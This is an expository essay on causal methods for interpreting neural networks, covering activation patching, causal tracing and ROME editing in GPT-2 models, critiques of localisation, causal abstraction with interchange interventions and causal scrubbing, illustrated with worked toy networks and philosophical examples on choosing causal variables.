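In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied Pearl's definitions to GPT-2, a family of OpenAI language models that are very small by current standards. In their main example, the model is given "The nurse said that" and assigns "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. For "The man said that", the probabilities are 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of about 13.1. They measured effects as proportional changes in this ratio, so the total effect of changing "nurse" to "man" is 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To find a neuron's indirect effect, they kept the word "nurse" but gave the neuron the activation it has for "man".

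The 2,873 prompts combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions. The average total effect was 112 in GPT-2 small and 225 in the largest version of GPT-2. It was only 0.12 in a small model with random weights, so the bias came from training.

When Vig and colleagues patched the neurons of GPT-2 small one at a time, the indirect effects added up to 4.0, but patching all the neurons together gave an effect of 112.3. They conclude that neurons amplify one another's effects. I suspect that part of the gap comes from measuring effects as proportional changes in a ratio. If ten neurons each double the ratio, each has an effect of 1 and the effects add up to 10, but together they multiply the ratio by 1,024, an effect of 1,023. However, Vig and colleagues report that their results hold under other measures.

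They also studied attention heads, the parts of an attention layer that separately determine how much each word draws on earlier ones. One prompt was "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which could continue with "was caring" (the nurse) or "was screaming" (the farmer). They changed "she" to "he" and patched the heads. In GPT-2 small, patching 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as patching all of them. The first six heads they selected were all in layers 4 and 5 of the model's 12 layers. Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect.

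The separate effects of heads came closer to adding up, and their sum was within about 11% of the joint effect across the versions of GPT-2. The direct and indirect effects also roughly added up to the total effect, which surprised Vig and colleagues because the network is far from linear. They show that the two add up to the total when a patch has the same effect in both directions, which was not true of h × x. The main findings also held in two other models that predict the next word, but less clearly in three models that fill in missing words.

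### Where GPT-2 recalls a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, wanted to find where a language model retrieves a fact such as the location of the Space Needle. They used GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, and a method called causal tracing, which needs three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle", while the researchers record every activation.
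2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", so the model will probably answer wrongly.
3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but put back one clean activation.

That activation's indirect effect, measured against the corrupted run, is the increase in the probability of "Seattle" from the second run to the third.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the layer-15 activations at the last token of the subject recovered 8.7 points. Activations in the final layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, as expected, because the model computes its prediction from them. The site in the middle layers, many steps before the answer, was a new finding. The MLP terms seemed to matter most there, since restoring them recovered up to 6.6 points,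 compared with 1.6 for attention.

Meng and colleagues tested the role of the MLPs with a form of path patching. They held the last subject token's MLP outputs at their corrupted values and restored the other activations as before. Restoring the lowest layers now had no effect, while restoring higher layers still worked almost as well. The lower layers therefore depended on the middle MLPs to affect the answer. Meng and colleagues proposed that these MLPs retrieve stored facts about the subject, and that attention later copies them to the end of the prompt.

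To test the proposal, Meng and colleagues developed ROME, a method that makes a small change to the weights of one MLP layer so that, for example, the model places the Space Needle in Paris. In a test with 10,000 statements, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. Ordinary further training of a single layer scored 99.6%, so this result alone is weak evidence about where facts are stored. They report that on a harder test, which they built from false statements, ROME's edits carried over to new wordings without disturbing other facts, while each of the other methods failed in one of these respects.

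*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) found that many facts do not show the pattern that Meng and colleagues reported. After an edit that changed Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed the edited sentence as intended. But ROME scored much lower on tests of whether an edit carries over when the fact is reversed (symmetry) or a word is replaced by a synonym (synonymy). The paper concludes that ROME changes associations between particular words, which falls short of changing the model's knowledge.

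### Whether the location shows where to edit

If tracing finds where a fact is stored, editing should work best there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, completes correctly. For each fact, they compared how much of the right answer's probability a layer restored with how well editing with ROME worked at that layer. At layer 6, where researchers normally apply ROME to this model, the correlation was −0.13, and at most layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

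Hase and colleagues found that ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer they tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. This is also a reason not to treat a successful edit as confirmation of a location, since the edit would have worked at almost any layer. They found much the same with other editing methods, measures and models. They also designed an editing task that closely resembled tracing, with noise on the subject and the right answer as the target. Tracing helped to predict success on this task, but much less than the choice of layer did.

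Researchers use tracing to find activations that carry a fact during a particular run, and editing to find weights they could change to get another answer. A successful edit shows that the layer can control the answer, which is true of almost every layer. This is much weaker than showing that the fact is stored there.

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) found the same problem with edits to activations. They tested Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, on questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Following earlier researchers, they used probes to choose the 16 heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a simple correction to these heads made the model more truthful, and the same procedure had much less effect on 16 random heads, which seemed to be strong evidence that the chosen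 heads were special.

They then trained the corrections to be as effective as possible. Correcting the chosen heads now worked about as well as retraining across all the heads, but correcting random heads often did too. When they tried 24 heads one at a time, five were as effective, and none of the five had stood out in the probing. The earlier difference had come largely from the simple correction, which used the same statistics as the probes. The heads found by probing kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, so they may still be connected with how the model ranks given answers.

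In 2026, Barez and colleagues still list knowledge editing via localisation as a safety application of interpretability, but they also list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding as a risk. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* reports experiments on GPT-2 in which some apparent differences between methods had no statistical support.

### Why a component with no effect may still matter

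In the toy system of McGrath and colleagues, setting x to 0 leaves the output y at 2, because a backup term rises from 0 to 2 and makes up for the loss. If we also hold the backup at 0, its value in the normal run, y falls to 0, so the ablation has a direct effect of −2. When McGrath and colleagues ablated one attention layer of a language model, another could compensate in a similar way.

Two causes can also hide each other without any compensation. Suppose an output is on if either A or B is on, and both are on. Ablating either one alone changes nothing because the other is enough to keep the output on. Aaron Mueller warns in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) that methods based on counterfactuals miss causes of this kind.

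Ablation can miss components that could each produce the output alone. If either A or B is enough, ablating one while the other is on changes nothing, but turning on either one in a run where both are off turns on the output. If the output needs both A and B, ablating either one from a run where both are on reveals its effect, while restoring just one in a run where both are off does nothing. Causal tracing restores activations to a corrupted run, so it can miss components that work only together.

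Philosophers discuss these cases under the heading of actual causation, which concerns what caused an outcome on a particular occasion. Joseph Halpern and Pearl developed a definition that allows other variables to be held fixed during the test. In Halpern's 2015 version, an event caused an outcome if both occurred and changing the event, while holding some set of other variables at their actual values, would have prevented the outcome. The event may involve several variables, but no unnecessary ones.

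This definition correctly counts x as a cause in the backup case, because changing x changes y when the backup is held at its actual value of 0. When A and B are each sufficient, holding B at its actual value doesn't reveal A's effect, because B is on. The 2015 version therefore counts A and B together as the cause, and each of them as part of it. Earlier versions allowed B to be switched off for the test, so they counted A and B as separate causes. To discover either arrangement in a network, researchers have to change more than one component.

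A network has too many groups of components to test them all. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and more than 10⁴³ groups of any size. Vig and colleagues built up groups by repeatedly adding the head that increased the effect most. This makes the search practical, but it can miss two heads that have no effect until both are patched.

The amount of checking needed depends on the question. An engineer may only want to know whether removing a component would stop some behaviour. If another component would take over, the answer is no, and an ordinary ablation will show that. But it doesn't show that the component did nothing in the normal run.

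### Activations that the network never produces

The backup in the toy system acts only after someone intervenes on x, so its response is a fact about the network but not part of how the network normally works. Patching can cause behavior that does not occur in normal operation even when no component compensates, because it can create combinations of activations that no input would produce.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, explain this with a circle. Suppose that, for inputs of a certain kind, a pair of activations always lies within distance 1 of a centre, which we take as the origin. Then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both normal. Patching the first number of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre, so it lies outside the circle. They prove that enough patches will always produce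 such a point unless the normal region is a box with its sides parallel to the axes, where every normal value of one activation can occur with every normal value of the others.

They also examined three common ways of changing activations in language models. Each produced activations that differed from natural ones more than natural ones differed from each other. Some researchers go further and multiply activations by as much as 15. In causal tracing, the corrupted run begins with numbers that do not represent any word.

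An abnormal activation is sometimes harmless. If the later layers use only the sign of an activation, changing it from 5 to 50 makes no difference to the output. But Grant and colleagues also construct a small network in which a patch gives a misleading result. Four activations, a, b, c and d, feed into three units:

unit 1 = 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5

unit 2 = b − 0.5

unit 3 = a + b − c − d

Negative results become zero. The network assigns an input to class A if the three units add up to more than zero, and to class B otherwise. Each class contains two kinds of input. To turn B into A, a researcher adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the activations for B.

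| Activations (a, b, c, d) | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A input (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Second A input (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| First B input (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Second B input (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B input, patched (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B input, patched (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

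Both patches change the class as the researcher predicted. But the first does so only through unit 3, which is zero on every natural input, so the network never normally uses this route.

A patch can also have an effect only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, to the network, along with a number that represents the context. When this number is 0.8, C normally scores −0.2, but after the first patch it scores 0.3, above the 0.25 for A and B. Someone who tested the patch only at lower context values would miss this effect.

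One possible remedy is to move the patched activations to the nearest point between natural ones. In the example, this gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which the network assigns to class B. Grant and colleagues take this to confirm that the original effect came from the abnormal activations. But this point is the average of the two natural inputs of class A, and the network still doesn't assign it to A. Averages of natural activations can therefore be unrepresentative too, which is a reason for caution about ablations that use them.

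A defender of patching can reply that any useful intervention has to create unusual combinations, as forcing a barometer's needle down on a day of high pressure does. If researchers allowed only normal combinations, they could never separate the effects of two components whose activations always vary together. This seems to me a sound defence of the causal claim, since the patch does change the output and unit 3 can affect the class. But it doesn't show that unit 3 has any effect when the network runs undisturbed.

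Grant and colleagues try to reduce the problem by adding a penalty to a method that learns which directions of activation to replace. The penalty applies when patched activations are far from natural ones that should have the same meaning. In a language model with seven billion weights, a small penalty brought patched activations closer to natural ones without making the method's predictions less accurate. On artificial data, the penalty reduced a measure of the distance from 0.032 to 0.007. Methods that kept patched activations closer to natural ones also tended to work better on new kinds of data.

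A hidden route may remain even when patched activations are closer to normal, and Grant and colleagues have no general test for which departures are harmful. They recommend that researchers report how far their patched activations depart from normal and repeat each test in varied contexts, since nobody can check every context.

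## Testing whether a network implements an algorithm

Patching can show that a component affects a network's output without showing what the component computes. Researchers often want to know whether a network uses a particular algorithm. Two algorithms can give the same answers through different intermediate results, so a test has to change an intermediate result in the network, make the matching change in the algorithm, and compare the outputs.

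### Two ways to find the larger number

Geiger and colleagues describe a small network that finds the larger of two positive numbers, x1 and x2. It has three hidden units, whose rules use ReLU, the function that turns negative sums into zero:

Y1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

Y2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

Y3 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

output = ½(Y1 + Y2 + Y3)

On the input (1, 3), the units have values 0, 2 and 4, and the output is 3. On (3, 1), they have values 2, 0 and 4, and the output is again 3. At most one of Y1 and Y2 is above zero, and their sum is always the distance between the two inputs. Adding that distance to the sum of the inputs gives twice the larger input.

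At least two algorithms do the same job:

- Algorithm A compares the inputs. Its variable W is 1 if x1 is at least as large as x2, and 0 otherwise. It returns x1 if W is 1 and x2 if W is 0.
- Algorithm B computes the absolute difference, D = |x1 − x2|, and returns ½(x1 + x2 + D).

For either algorithm, the natural place to look for the intermediate result is the pair of units Y1 and Y2. The pair determines both W, which is 1 exactly when Y2 is 0, and D, which is Y1 + Y2. A suitable probe could therefore recover either variable from the pair without error, so probing cannot decide between the algorithms.

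### Intervene and then translate, or translate and then intervene

*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) examines when a detailed causal model and a simpler one can both be right about the same system. For example, physicists can describe a litre of gas by the motions of about 10²² particles or by its temperature and pressure. To predict the effect of heating the gas, they could calculate the new motions of all the particles and work out the temperature from them, or they could reason about the temperature directly. If both models are right, the two methods give the same answer. The simpler model is an exact transformation of the detailed one if the methods agree for every intervention under consideration.

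For models without randomness, Geiger and colleagues write the condition as

τ(Solve(L_i)) = Solve(H_ω(i)).

The symbols have these meanings:

- L is the low-level model, such as a network, and H is the high-level model, such as an algorithm.
- i is an intervention on L, and L_i is the low-level model after that intervention.
- Solve gives the values of all the variables in a model.
- τ (tau) translates the values of the low-level variables into values of the high-level ones.
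- ω (omega) translates an intervention on L into an intervention on H.

The left side is the result of intervening and then translating, and the right side is the result of doing these in the reverse order. In the original definition by Rubenstein and colleagues, both sides are probability distributions.

With algorithm B as the high-level model, we can check an intervention by two routes. In the first, we run the network on (1, 3) with Y1 set to 2 and Y2 set to 0. Y3 stays at 4, so the output is 3, and translating the result gives D = 2 and an output of 3. In the second, we translate the intervention into "set D to 2" and run algorithm B on inputs 1 and 3, which returns ½(1 + 3 + 2) = 3. The routes agree in this case, but the definition requires them to agree for every intervention that ω covers.

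Rubenstein and colleagues place two conditions on ω. First, every intervention on the high-level model must have at least one low-level counterpart, so that the high-level model includes no change that is impossible in the low-level one. Second, if one intervention includes another, its translation must include the other's translation. For example, if a room has two light bulbs, removing both includes removing the first, so the translation of "remove both" must include the translation of "remove the first".

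Only some summaries of a system allow an exact transformation. Suppose two causes, X1 and X2, have two effects, P = X1 + 3·X2 and Q = 2·X1. Each cause adds three times its own value to the total of the effects, so the average effect is always three times the average cause. Setting the causes to 4 and 0 gives effects of 4 and 8, and setting them to 0 and 4 gives effects of 12 and 0. The average effect is 6 both times. If the second rule is changed to Q = 2·X1 + X2, the first setting still gives an average effect of 6, but the second gives 8, although the average cause is 2 in both. The average effect can then no longer be predicted from the average cause alone. Total cholesterol, the historical example Rubenstein and colleagues use, fails as a cause of heart disease for the same reason.

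### Constructive abstraction

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, argue that the definition of exact transformation is far too broad, because it can relate models that differ in important ways. One reason is that particular probabilities can hide a difference between models. In the first two-coin model, for example, the treatment does nothing, while in the second it helps some patients and harms the rest. If the second coin is fair, both models give the same recovery rates, so each is an exact transformation of the other. If that coin lands heads 90% of the time, 90% of patients in the first model recover whether or not they are treated, but in the second model 90% of treated patients recover and only 10% of untreated patients do.

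Beckers and Halpern's other reason is that researchers can choose ω separately from τ, and a well-chosen ω can hide that the two models allow quite different interventions. They therefore tighten the definition in several steps, making the match independent of any particular probabilities, deriving ω from τ, and requiring the high-level model to allow every intervention on its variables. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) likewise sets exact transformation aside as "arguably too flexible".

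The strictest version is constructive abstraction, in which each high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables and the groups do not overlap. Beckers and Halpern expect it to be the most useful version in practice. They also conjectured that the next strictest version is equivalent to it under minor technical conditions. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples that satisfy the next strictest version but whose low-level variables cannot be grouped this way.

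A vote on a proposal shows how a group of low-level variables can correspond to one high-level variable. Suppose there are 99 voters in three groups of 33. The low-level model has a variable for each vote, while the high-level model has only the number of yes votes in each group and the overall result. If the groups cast 20, 15 and 16 yes votes, the proposal passes with 51. Setting the first number to 10 in the high-level model reduces the total to 41, so the proposal fails. Someone could make the same change in the low-level model by setting any 10 of the first group's votes to yes and the rest to no, and the proposal would fail whichever 10 they chose.

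Changing a single vote does not correspond to a definite intervention in the high-level model, because the group's total also depends on the other 32 votes. Constructive abstraction therefore translates only interventions that set every low-level variable in a group.

An alignment map states which low-level variables belong to which high-level variable, and how to translate their values. Once researchers have specified the translation for each group, they have specified τ completely, as *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* points out. Some low-level variables may have no high-level counterpart. For algorithm B, the alignment map is:

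| Part of the network | Variable in algorithm B | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| x1 and x2 | x1 and x2 | unchanged |
| Y1 and Y2 | D | Y1 + Y2 |
| Y3 | none | |
| output | output | unchanged |

When Geiger and colleagues leave out a unit such as Y3, they preserve its effect by substituting its rule into the rules for the variables it affects, a step known as marginalisation. In this network the output's rule becomes ½(Y1 + Y2 + x1 + x2).

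B is a constructive abstraction of the network. Without intervention, Y1 + Y2 equals |x1 − x2|, which is B's rule for D. Whatever values an intervention gives Y1 and Y2, the network's output depends only on their sum, in the same way that B's output depends on D. The two routes therefore agree for every input and every setting of Y1 and Y2.

### Interchange interventions

For most networks nobody can write such a proof, so researchers run experiments. In an interchange intervention, they run a model on a base input but set some variable to the value it takes on a source input. They do this to both the network and the algorithm, using the same two inputs, and compare the outputs. The intervention on the network is activation patching, but here the algorithm's output also provides an exact prediction for each patch.

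With this method, researchers don't have to specify how activations encode a variable. If they run both models on the input (3, 1), the network has activations (2, 0) and algorithm B has D = 2, so (2, 0) must stand for 2. Geiger and colleagues build the whole translation this way, one input at a time. If two inputs produce the same activations but different values of the algorithm's variable, the construction fails and the proposed abstraction is false.

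The inputs (1, 3) and (3, 1) give four combinations of base and source. In each, the network takes Y1 and Y2 from the source, algorithm A takes W, and algorithm B takes D.

| Base | Source | Network | Algorithm A | Algorithm B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | (1, 3) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 3) | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| (3, 1) | (1, 3) | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| (3, 1) | (3, 1) | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In the second row, the source gives W the value 1, so algorithm A returns the first number of the base input, 1. The network still outputs 3, because the distance between the numbers is the same in both inputs.

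Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. As a formula, it is

E[1(network's output after i = algorithm's output after ω(i))],

where 1(…) is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false, and E is the average over the interventions i that the researcher samples. Algorithm A scores 50% and algorithm B scores 100%. When base and source are the same input, the intervention changes nothing, so the first and last rows only test whether the algorithm gives the right answers in ordinary use. On the other two rows A scores zero.

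The score depends on the choice of inputs. In this network, algorithm A gives the right prediction exactly when x1 − x2 is the same in the base and the source. If the inputs are all pairs of whole numbers from 1 to 10, this is true of 670 of the 10,000 combinations, so A scores 6.7%. But if a researcher used only inputs whose second number is larger by two, such as (1, 3), (2, 4) and (5, 7), A would score 100%. Algorithm B scores 100% on any set of inputs.

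Testing whether a network implements an algorithm with several intermediate variables requires changing more than one of them at once. Suppose a network computes the same yes-or-no answer in five separate units and outputs the majority. If researchers replace one unit's answer at a time, the units are always unanimous or split four to one. The results would also fit an algorithm that says yes if at least two units say yes, or one that requires at least four. Replacing two answers at once splits the units three to two, which rules out both alternatives.

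The number of combinations to test grows quickly with the number of inputs and variables. In another example from Geiger and colleagues, the input is two pairs of shapes, and the correct output is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The proposed algorithm has one variable for whether the first pair matches and one for whether the second does. For the base input pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square, the answer is "false". If the second variable's value is taken from a source input that ends in two triangles, the answer should become "true". With three possible shapes there are 81 inputs, which give 6,561 combinations of base and source for a single variable, or 531,441 if each variable can have its own source. Geiger and colleagues report that a network they built by hand for this task passes every test. A language model has too many possible inputs for researchers to test every combination,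 so they can only test a sample.

### A published example that fails the test

Geiger and colleagues' *Causal Abstraction* presents algorithm A as a constructive abstraction of the maximum network. This is a mistake, because A fails in the middle two rows of the table above, which a constructive abstraction could not do.

They derive A from the network in three steps. First they marginalise Y3. Then they combine Y1 and Y2 into one variable, whose value is the pair. Finally they merge the pair's values into two, one for each result of the comparison. The first two steps are sound, but the third merges pairs that have different effects. On the base input (1, 3), setting the pair to (2, 0) gives an output of 3, while setting it to (4, 0) gives 4. A returns 1 in both cases, because both pairs translate to W = 1.

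No other way of merging the values would make A match the network. Fixing Y1 and Y2 makes the network's output half the sum of the inputs plus a constant, while fixing W makes A's output one of the inputs. No constant makes these outputs agree on every input. Matching W with a different group of the three hidden units does not help either. After some interchange interventions, the network's output is neither of the two input numbers. If the base is (1, 3) and the source is (5, 2), the pair (Y1, Y2) becomes (3, 0) and the output is 3.5, as B predicts.

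The printed rule for the third step also contains a slip. It sets W to 1 whenever Y1 is at least zero, which is always true because ReLU never outputs a negative number. Checking whether Y2 is 0 would give the intended comparison, but A would still make the wrong predictions. The mistake affects only the example. It does not affect the definition of constructive abstraction or the result the example was meant to illustrate, that any alignment map can be broken down into these three kinds of step.

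This mistake is easy to make because A describes every ordinary run of the network correctly. On any input, the pair shows which number is larger, and the output is that number. A is wrong only about what the output would be if the pair had come from another input. An explanation can therefore seem right even to experts until someone works through an interchange intervention.

### Approximate abstraction

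Constructive abstraction is all-or-nothing, but a proposed algorithm usually fits a real network only some of the time. Geiger and colleagues define a graded version, which requires choosing how to measure the distance between the network's result and the algorithm's, which interventions to sample and how often, and how to combine the distances into one number. Interchange intervention accuracy is a special case that scores each pair of outputs as the same or different and averages the scores.

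Another of their examples shows why these choices matter. The low-level model adds any two whole numbers, while the high-level model adds only multiples of ten. We translate from the low level to the high level by rounding down to a multiple of ten. For 27 + 35, the low-level answer is 62, which rounds down to 60, but the high-level model computes 20 + 30 = 50. The error is 10 when the last digits add up to ten or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, and zero otherwise. The average error is 4.5, the largest is 10, and a score that counted exact matches would be 55%.

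According to Geiger and colleagues, *Approximate Causal Abstraction* measures the largest distance over all the low-level interventions. This is much stricter than taking an average, because one bad case is enough to ruin the result. Geiger and colleagues let the user choose between the maximum and the average, and they suggest that, for safety, some kinds of input may need an explanation that is accurate without exception. A high average score cannot guarantee this, because an algorithm that scores 99% could still be wrong about the inputs that led people to study the network.

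### What interchange interventions leave untested

Constructive abstraction requires the two routes to agree whatever values a group of low-level variables is set to. An interchange intervention can only set a group to values that the network produces on some input, so it tests a weaker relation. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, call this relation interchange abstraction and show that it is exactly constructive abstraction restricted to those values.

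A variant of the maximum network that outputs ½(Y1 + Y2 + Y3) + Y1 × Y2 shows the difference. On every input, at least one of Y1 and Y2 is zero, so the extra term is zero too. It remains zero in every interchange intervention that takes the pair from one source, and algorithm B scores 100%. But if Y1 and Y2 are both set to 5 on the input (1, 3), the variant outputs 32, while algorithm B, with D = 10, returns 7, as the original network would.

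Whether B is a constructive abstraction of the variant depends on which values the definition requires a translation for. Beckers and Halpern require one for every possible value, so (5, 5) counts against B. Geiger and colleagues allow the translation to be undefined for values that no input produces, so the test with (5, 5) falls outside the claim. Their version seems reasonable if the claim is about how the network handles its inputs. It is not enough for someone who plans to control a network by setting its activations to values that no input produces, because the algorithm may then be no guide to what the network will do.

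Interchange interventions can still create the unnatural combinations that Grant and colleagues warned about, because the restriction applies to each group of variables separately. If the base is (1, 3) and the source is (9, 1), Y1 becomes 8 while Y3 stays at 4, but no two positive numbers have a difference of 8 and a sum of 4.

Interchange intervention accuracy is even weaker than interchange abstraction, because it compares only the final outputs. A description can therefore score 100% even if it includes a variable that the network doesn't compute, provided the variable has no effect on the output. For example, the third unit of the adding network B holds a + b but doesn't affect the output. Suppose an otherwise correct description of B includes the false claim that this unit holds a × c, which the output ignores. Replacing the unit's activation never changes the network's output, and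 replacing a × c never changes the algorithm's, so the description still scores 100%. Comparing the intermediate values would expose the error, because the inputs (1, 3, 5) and (1, 3, 6) give the third unit the same activation, 4, but a × c is 5 for the first and 6 for the second.

### Causal scrubbing and other tests

In 2022, Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed a different test, causal scrubbing. It relies on the fact that an algorithm implies which differences between inputs should not matter. If algorithm B is right, for example, then (1, 3), (3, 1) and (2, 4) are interchangeable as sources for Y1 and Y2, because D is 2 for all of them. Geiger and colleagues describe the procedure as a recursion that starts from the output:

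1. Choose a base input.
2. For each part of the network that the hypothesis says is relevant, draw another input at random on which the algorithm's variable has the same value.
3. For each part that the hypothesis says is irrelevant, draw any input at random.
4. Repeat these steps for whatever feeds into each part, back to the network's inputs.
5. Run the network with the resulting activations and check how much of its performance survives.

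In this test, researchers use the algorithm only to decide which inputs are interchangeable, and never intervene on it. If the hypothesis is right, swapping those inputs should not hurt the network's performance.

With Y3 marginalised, algorithm B passes this test on any set of inputs, but algorithm A fails on many. For example, (1, 3) and (1, 5) both have W = 0, but if the base is (1, 3) and the pair comes from (1, 5), the output rises from 3 to 4. A does pass if the only inputs are (1, 3) and (3, 1), because W differs between them, so each can be replaced only by itself and nothing in the network changes. More generally, a hypothesis that treats every detail of the input as relevant always passes, because scrubbing then permits no replacements.

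The way researchers score the result can also conceal errors. With (1, 3) and (1, 5) as the only inputs, the outputs should be 3 and 5. Scrubbing under algorithm A gives 3 or 4 for the first and 4 or 5 for the second. Half of the outputs change, but the average stays at 4, so a researcher would miss the damage by comparing averages and find it by comparing individual runs.

Researchers can also check an algorithm one rule at a time, a test for what they call a locally consistent abstraction. Starting from the activations that feed into one step of the network, they either run the step and translate the result into the algorithm's terms, or translate the activations first and then apply the algorithm's rule. The two results should agree. Because the test leaves out later steps, small errors do not accumulate. For example, if the network simulates a chaotic system, such as a double pendulum,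 and the algorithm is the same calculation with fewer decimal places, each step will match almost perfectly, although the final outputs may be completely different. Lorenz and Tull define a similar but stricter relation, mechanism-level abstraction, in which every rule of the algorithm must correspond to its own piece of the low-level model.

Each of these tests accepts some hypothesis that another would reject. In the table below, the local check uses activations from a single run, and the scrubbing result is the number of runs in which the output stays the same.

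| Hypothesis | Interchange accuracy | Causal scrubbing | Local check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maximum network follows algorithm A (inputs (1, 3) and (3, 1) only) | fails | passes | passes |
| The idle unit of the adding network holds a × c | passes | passes | fails |
| Two units that cancel each other are irrelevant | passes | fails | passes |

The third hypothesis concerns a toy network with inputs u and v and three units, p = u, q = −u and r = v. The output is p + q + r, which always equals v. The hypothesis is that the network copies v through r, and that p and q are irrelevant. Interchange interventions on r always confirm this. But causal scrubbing, as described by Geiger and colleagues, draws a separate random input for each irrelevant connection. If v is 3, and p comes from a run with u = 2 while q comes from a run with u = 5, the output is 2 − 5 + 3 = 0 instead of 3.

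Interchange accuracy gives the better result for the first hypothesis, because algorithm A wrongly predicts what would happen if W changed. The local check gives the better result for the second, because it is the only one of the three that tests what the idle unit contains. The third is harder to judge. The claim that p and q are irrelevant may mean that the pair makes no difference to the output, which is true. It may also mean that either unit could change without affecting the output, which is false because p and q cancel only when both receive the same u.

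## Choosing the variables to intervene on

To use interchange interventions, causal scrubbing or the local check, researchers must first guess which activations to group into a variable. In the maximum network the useful variable was Y1 + Y2, which was easy to find because the network had only three hidden units. A layer of a language model can have thousands of activations, which researchers could combine into variables in infinitely many ways. Medical researchers had a similar problem with cholesterol.

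### One variable, several ways to set it

Someone who sets a person's total cholesterol has not yet decided how much of it will be harmful LDL and how much protective HDL. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (2004), use an invented population to show how much this can matter:

| HDL | LDL | Total | Share of population | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
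| Low | Low | Low | 0.48 | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.12 | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.32 | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.08 | 0.3 |

Setting total cholesterol to Medium gives a risk of 0.1 if HDL is the high component and 0.8 if LDL is. The average risk in the population is 0.48, so the same manipulation can lower or raise the risk. Among people whose total is Medium without treatment, the risk is 0.61. This is a mixture of the two risks, so it can't be used to predict the result of setting the total in either way.

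A randomised trial would not reveal the problem. If the drug in the trial raised HDL and lowered LDL, the measured risk would be 0.1, and doctors could not tell from the data that another drug with the same effect on total cholesterol might give a risk of 0.8. Spirtes and Scheines think it is better to report both figures, or to answer "can't tell", than to give one figure as the effect of total cholesterol.

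In a second version of the example, both ways of reaching Medium give a 0.3 risk of heart disease, so total cholesterol has a single effect on heart disease. But it has no single effect on another disease that depends only on HDL. So whether a variable is suitable to intervene on depends on which effect we want to predict. The second version also violates the faithfulness condition, because heart disease is independent of HDL and LDL given the total only because the two risks happen to be equal. Spirtes and Scheines modify the condition to allow such cases.

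### The pigeon that pecks at red

Philosophers discuss a related question under the name of proportionality. Stephen Yablo, in *Mental Causation* (1992), imagines a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red. It sees a scarlet triangle and pecks. The scarlet colour was enough to make the pigeon peck, but crimson would have had the same effect. Yablo concludes that the triangle's being red is a better candidate for the cause than its being scarlet, because the particular shade makes no difference to whether the pigeon pecks.

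Suppose a pigeon pecks at triangles of any shade of red and at no others. On the interventionist account, a variable with the values "scarlet" and "not scarlet" is ambiguous to set, because different ways of setting it to "not scarlet" have different effects. If someone paints the triangle crimson, the pigeon still pecks, but if they paint it blue, the pigeon does not. A variable with the values "red" and "not red" has one effect at each value. Woodward (2016) recommends variables that people could set separately and whose effects do not depend on how someone sets them.

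The maximum network can likewise be described too coarsely or too finely. Algorithm A's variable W is too coarse because it merges values of the pair (Y1, Y2) that have different effects. The full pair is too fine because it distinguishes (2, 0) from (0, 2), which lead to the same output. The distance D = Y1 + Y2 differs between two values of the pair exactly when their effects differ.

### The same system in new variables

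Proportionality helps when one variable is a summary of others. It doesn't help when two sets of variables contain exactly the same information. Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, considers two particles that sit at positions p1 and p2 on a line and do not affect each other. We can describe them just as completely with

C = 2·p1 + p2

D = p1 + 2·p2

because p1 = (2C − D)/3 and p2 = (2D − C)/3. If the particles are at 2 and 3, then C is 7 and D is 8.

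Moving the first particle to 0 and leaving the second alone changes C to 3 and D to 6, so it is an intervention on one position but on both of the new variables. Likewise, changing C from 7 to 4 while D stays at 8 is an intervention on one new variable but on both positions, since it moves the first particle to 0 and the second to 4. Whether an intervention changes one variable and leaves the rest alone therefore depends on which variables are used.

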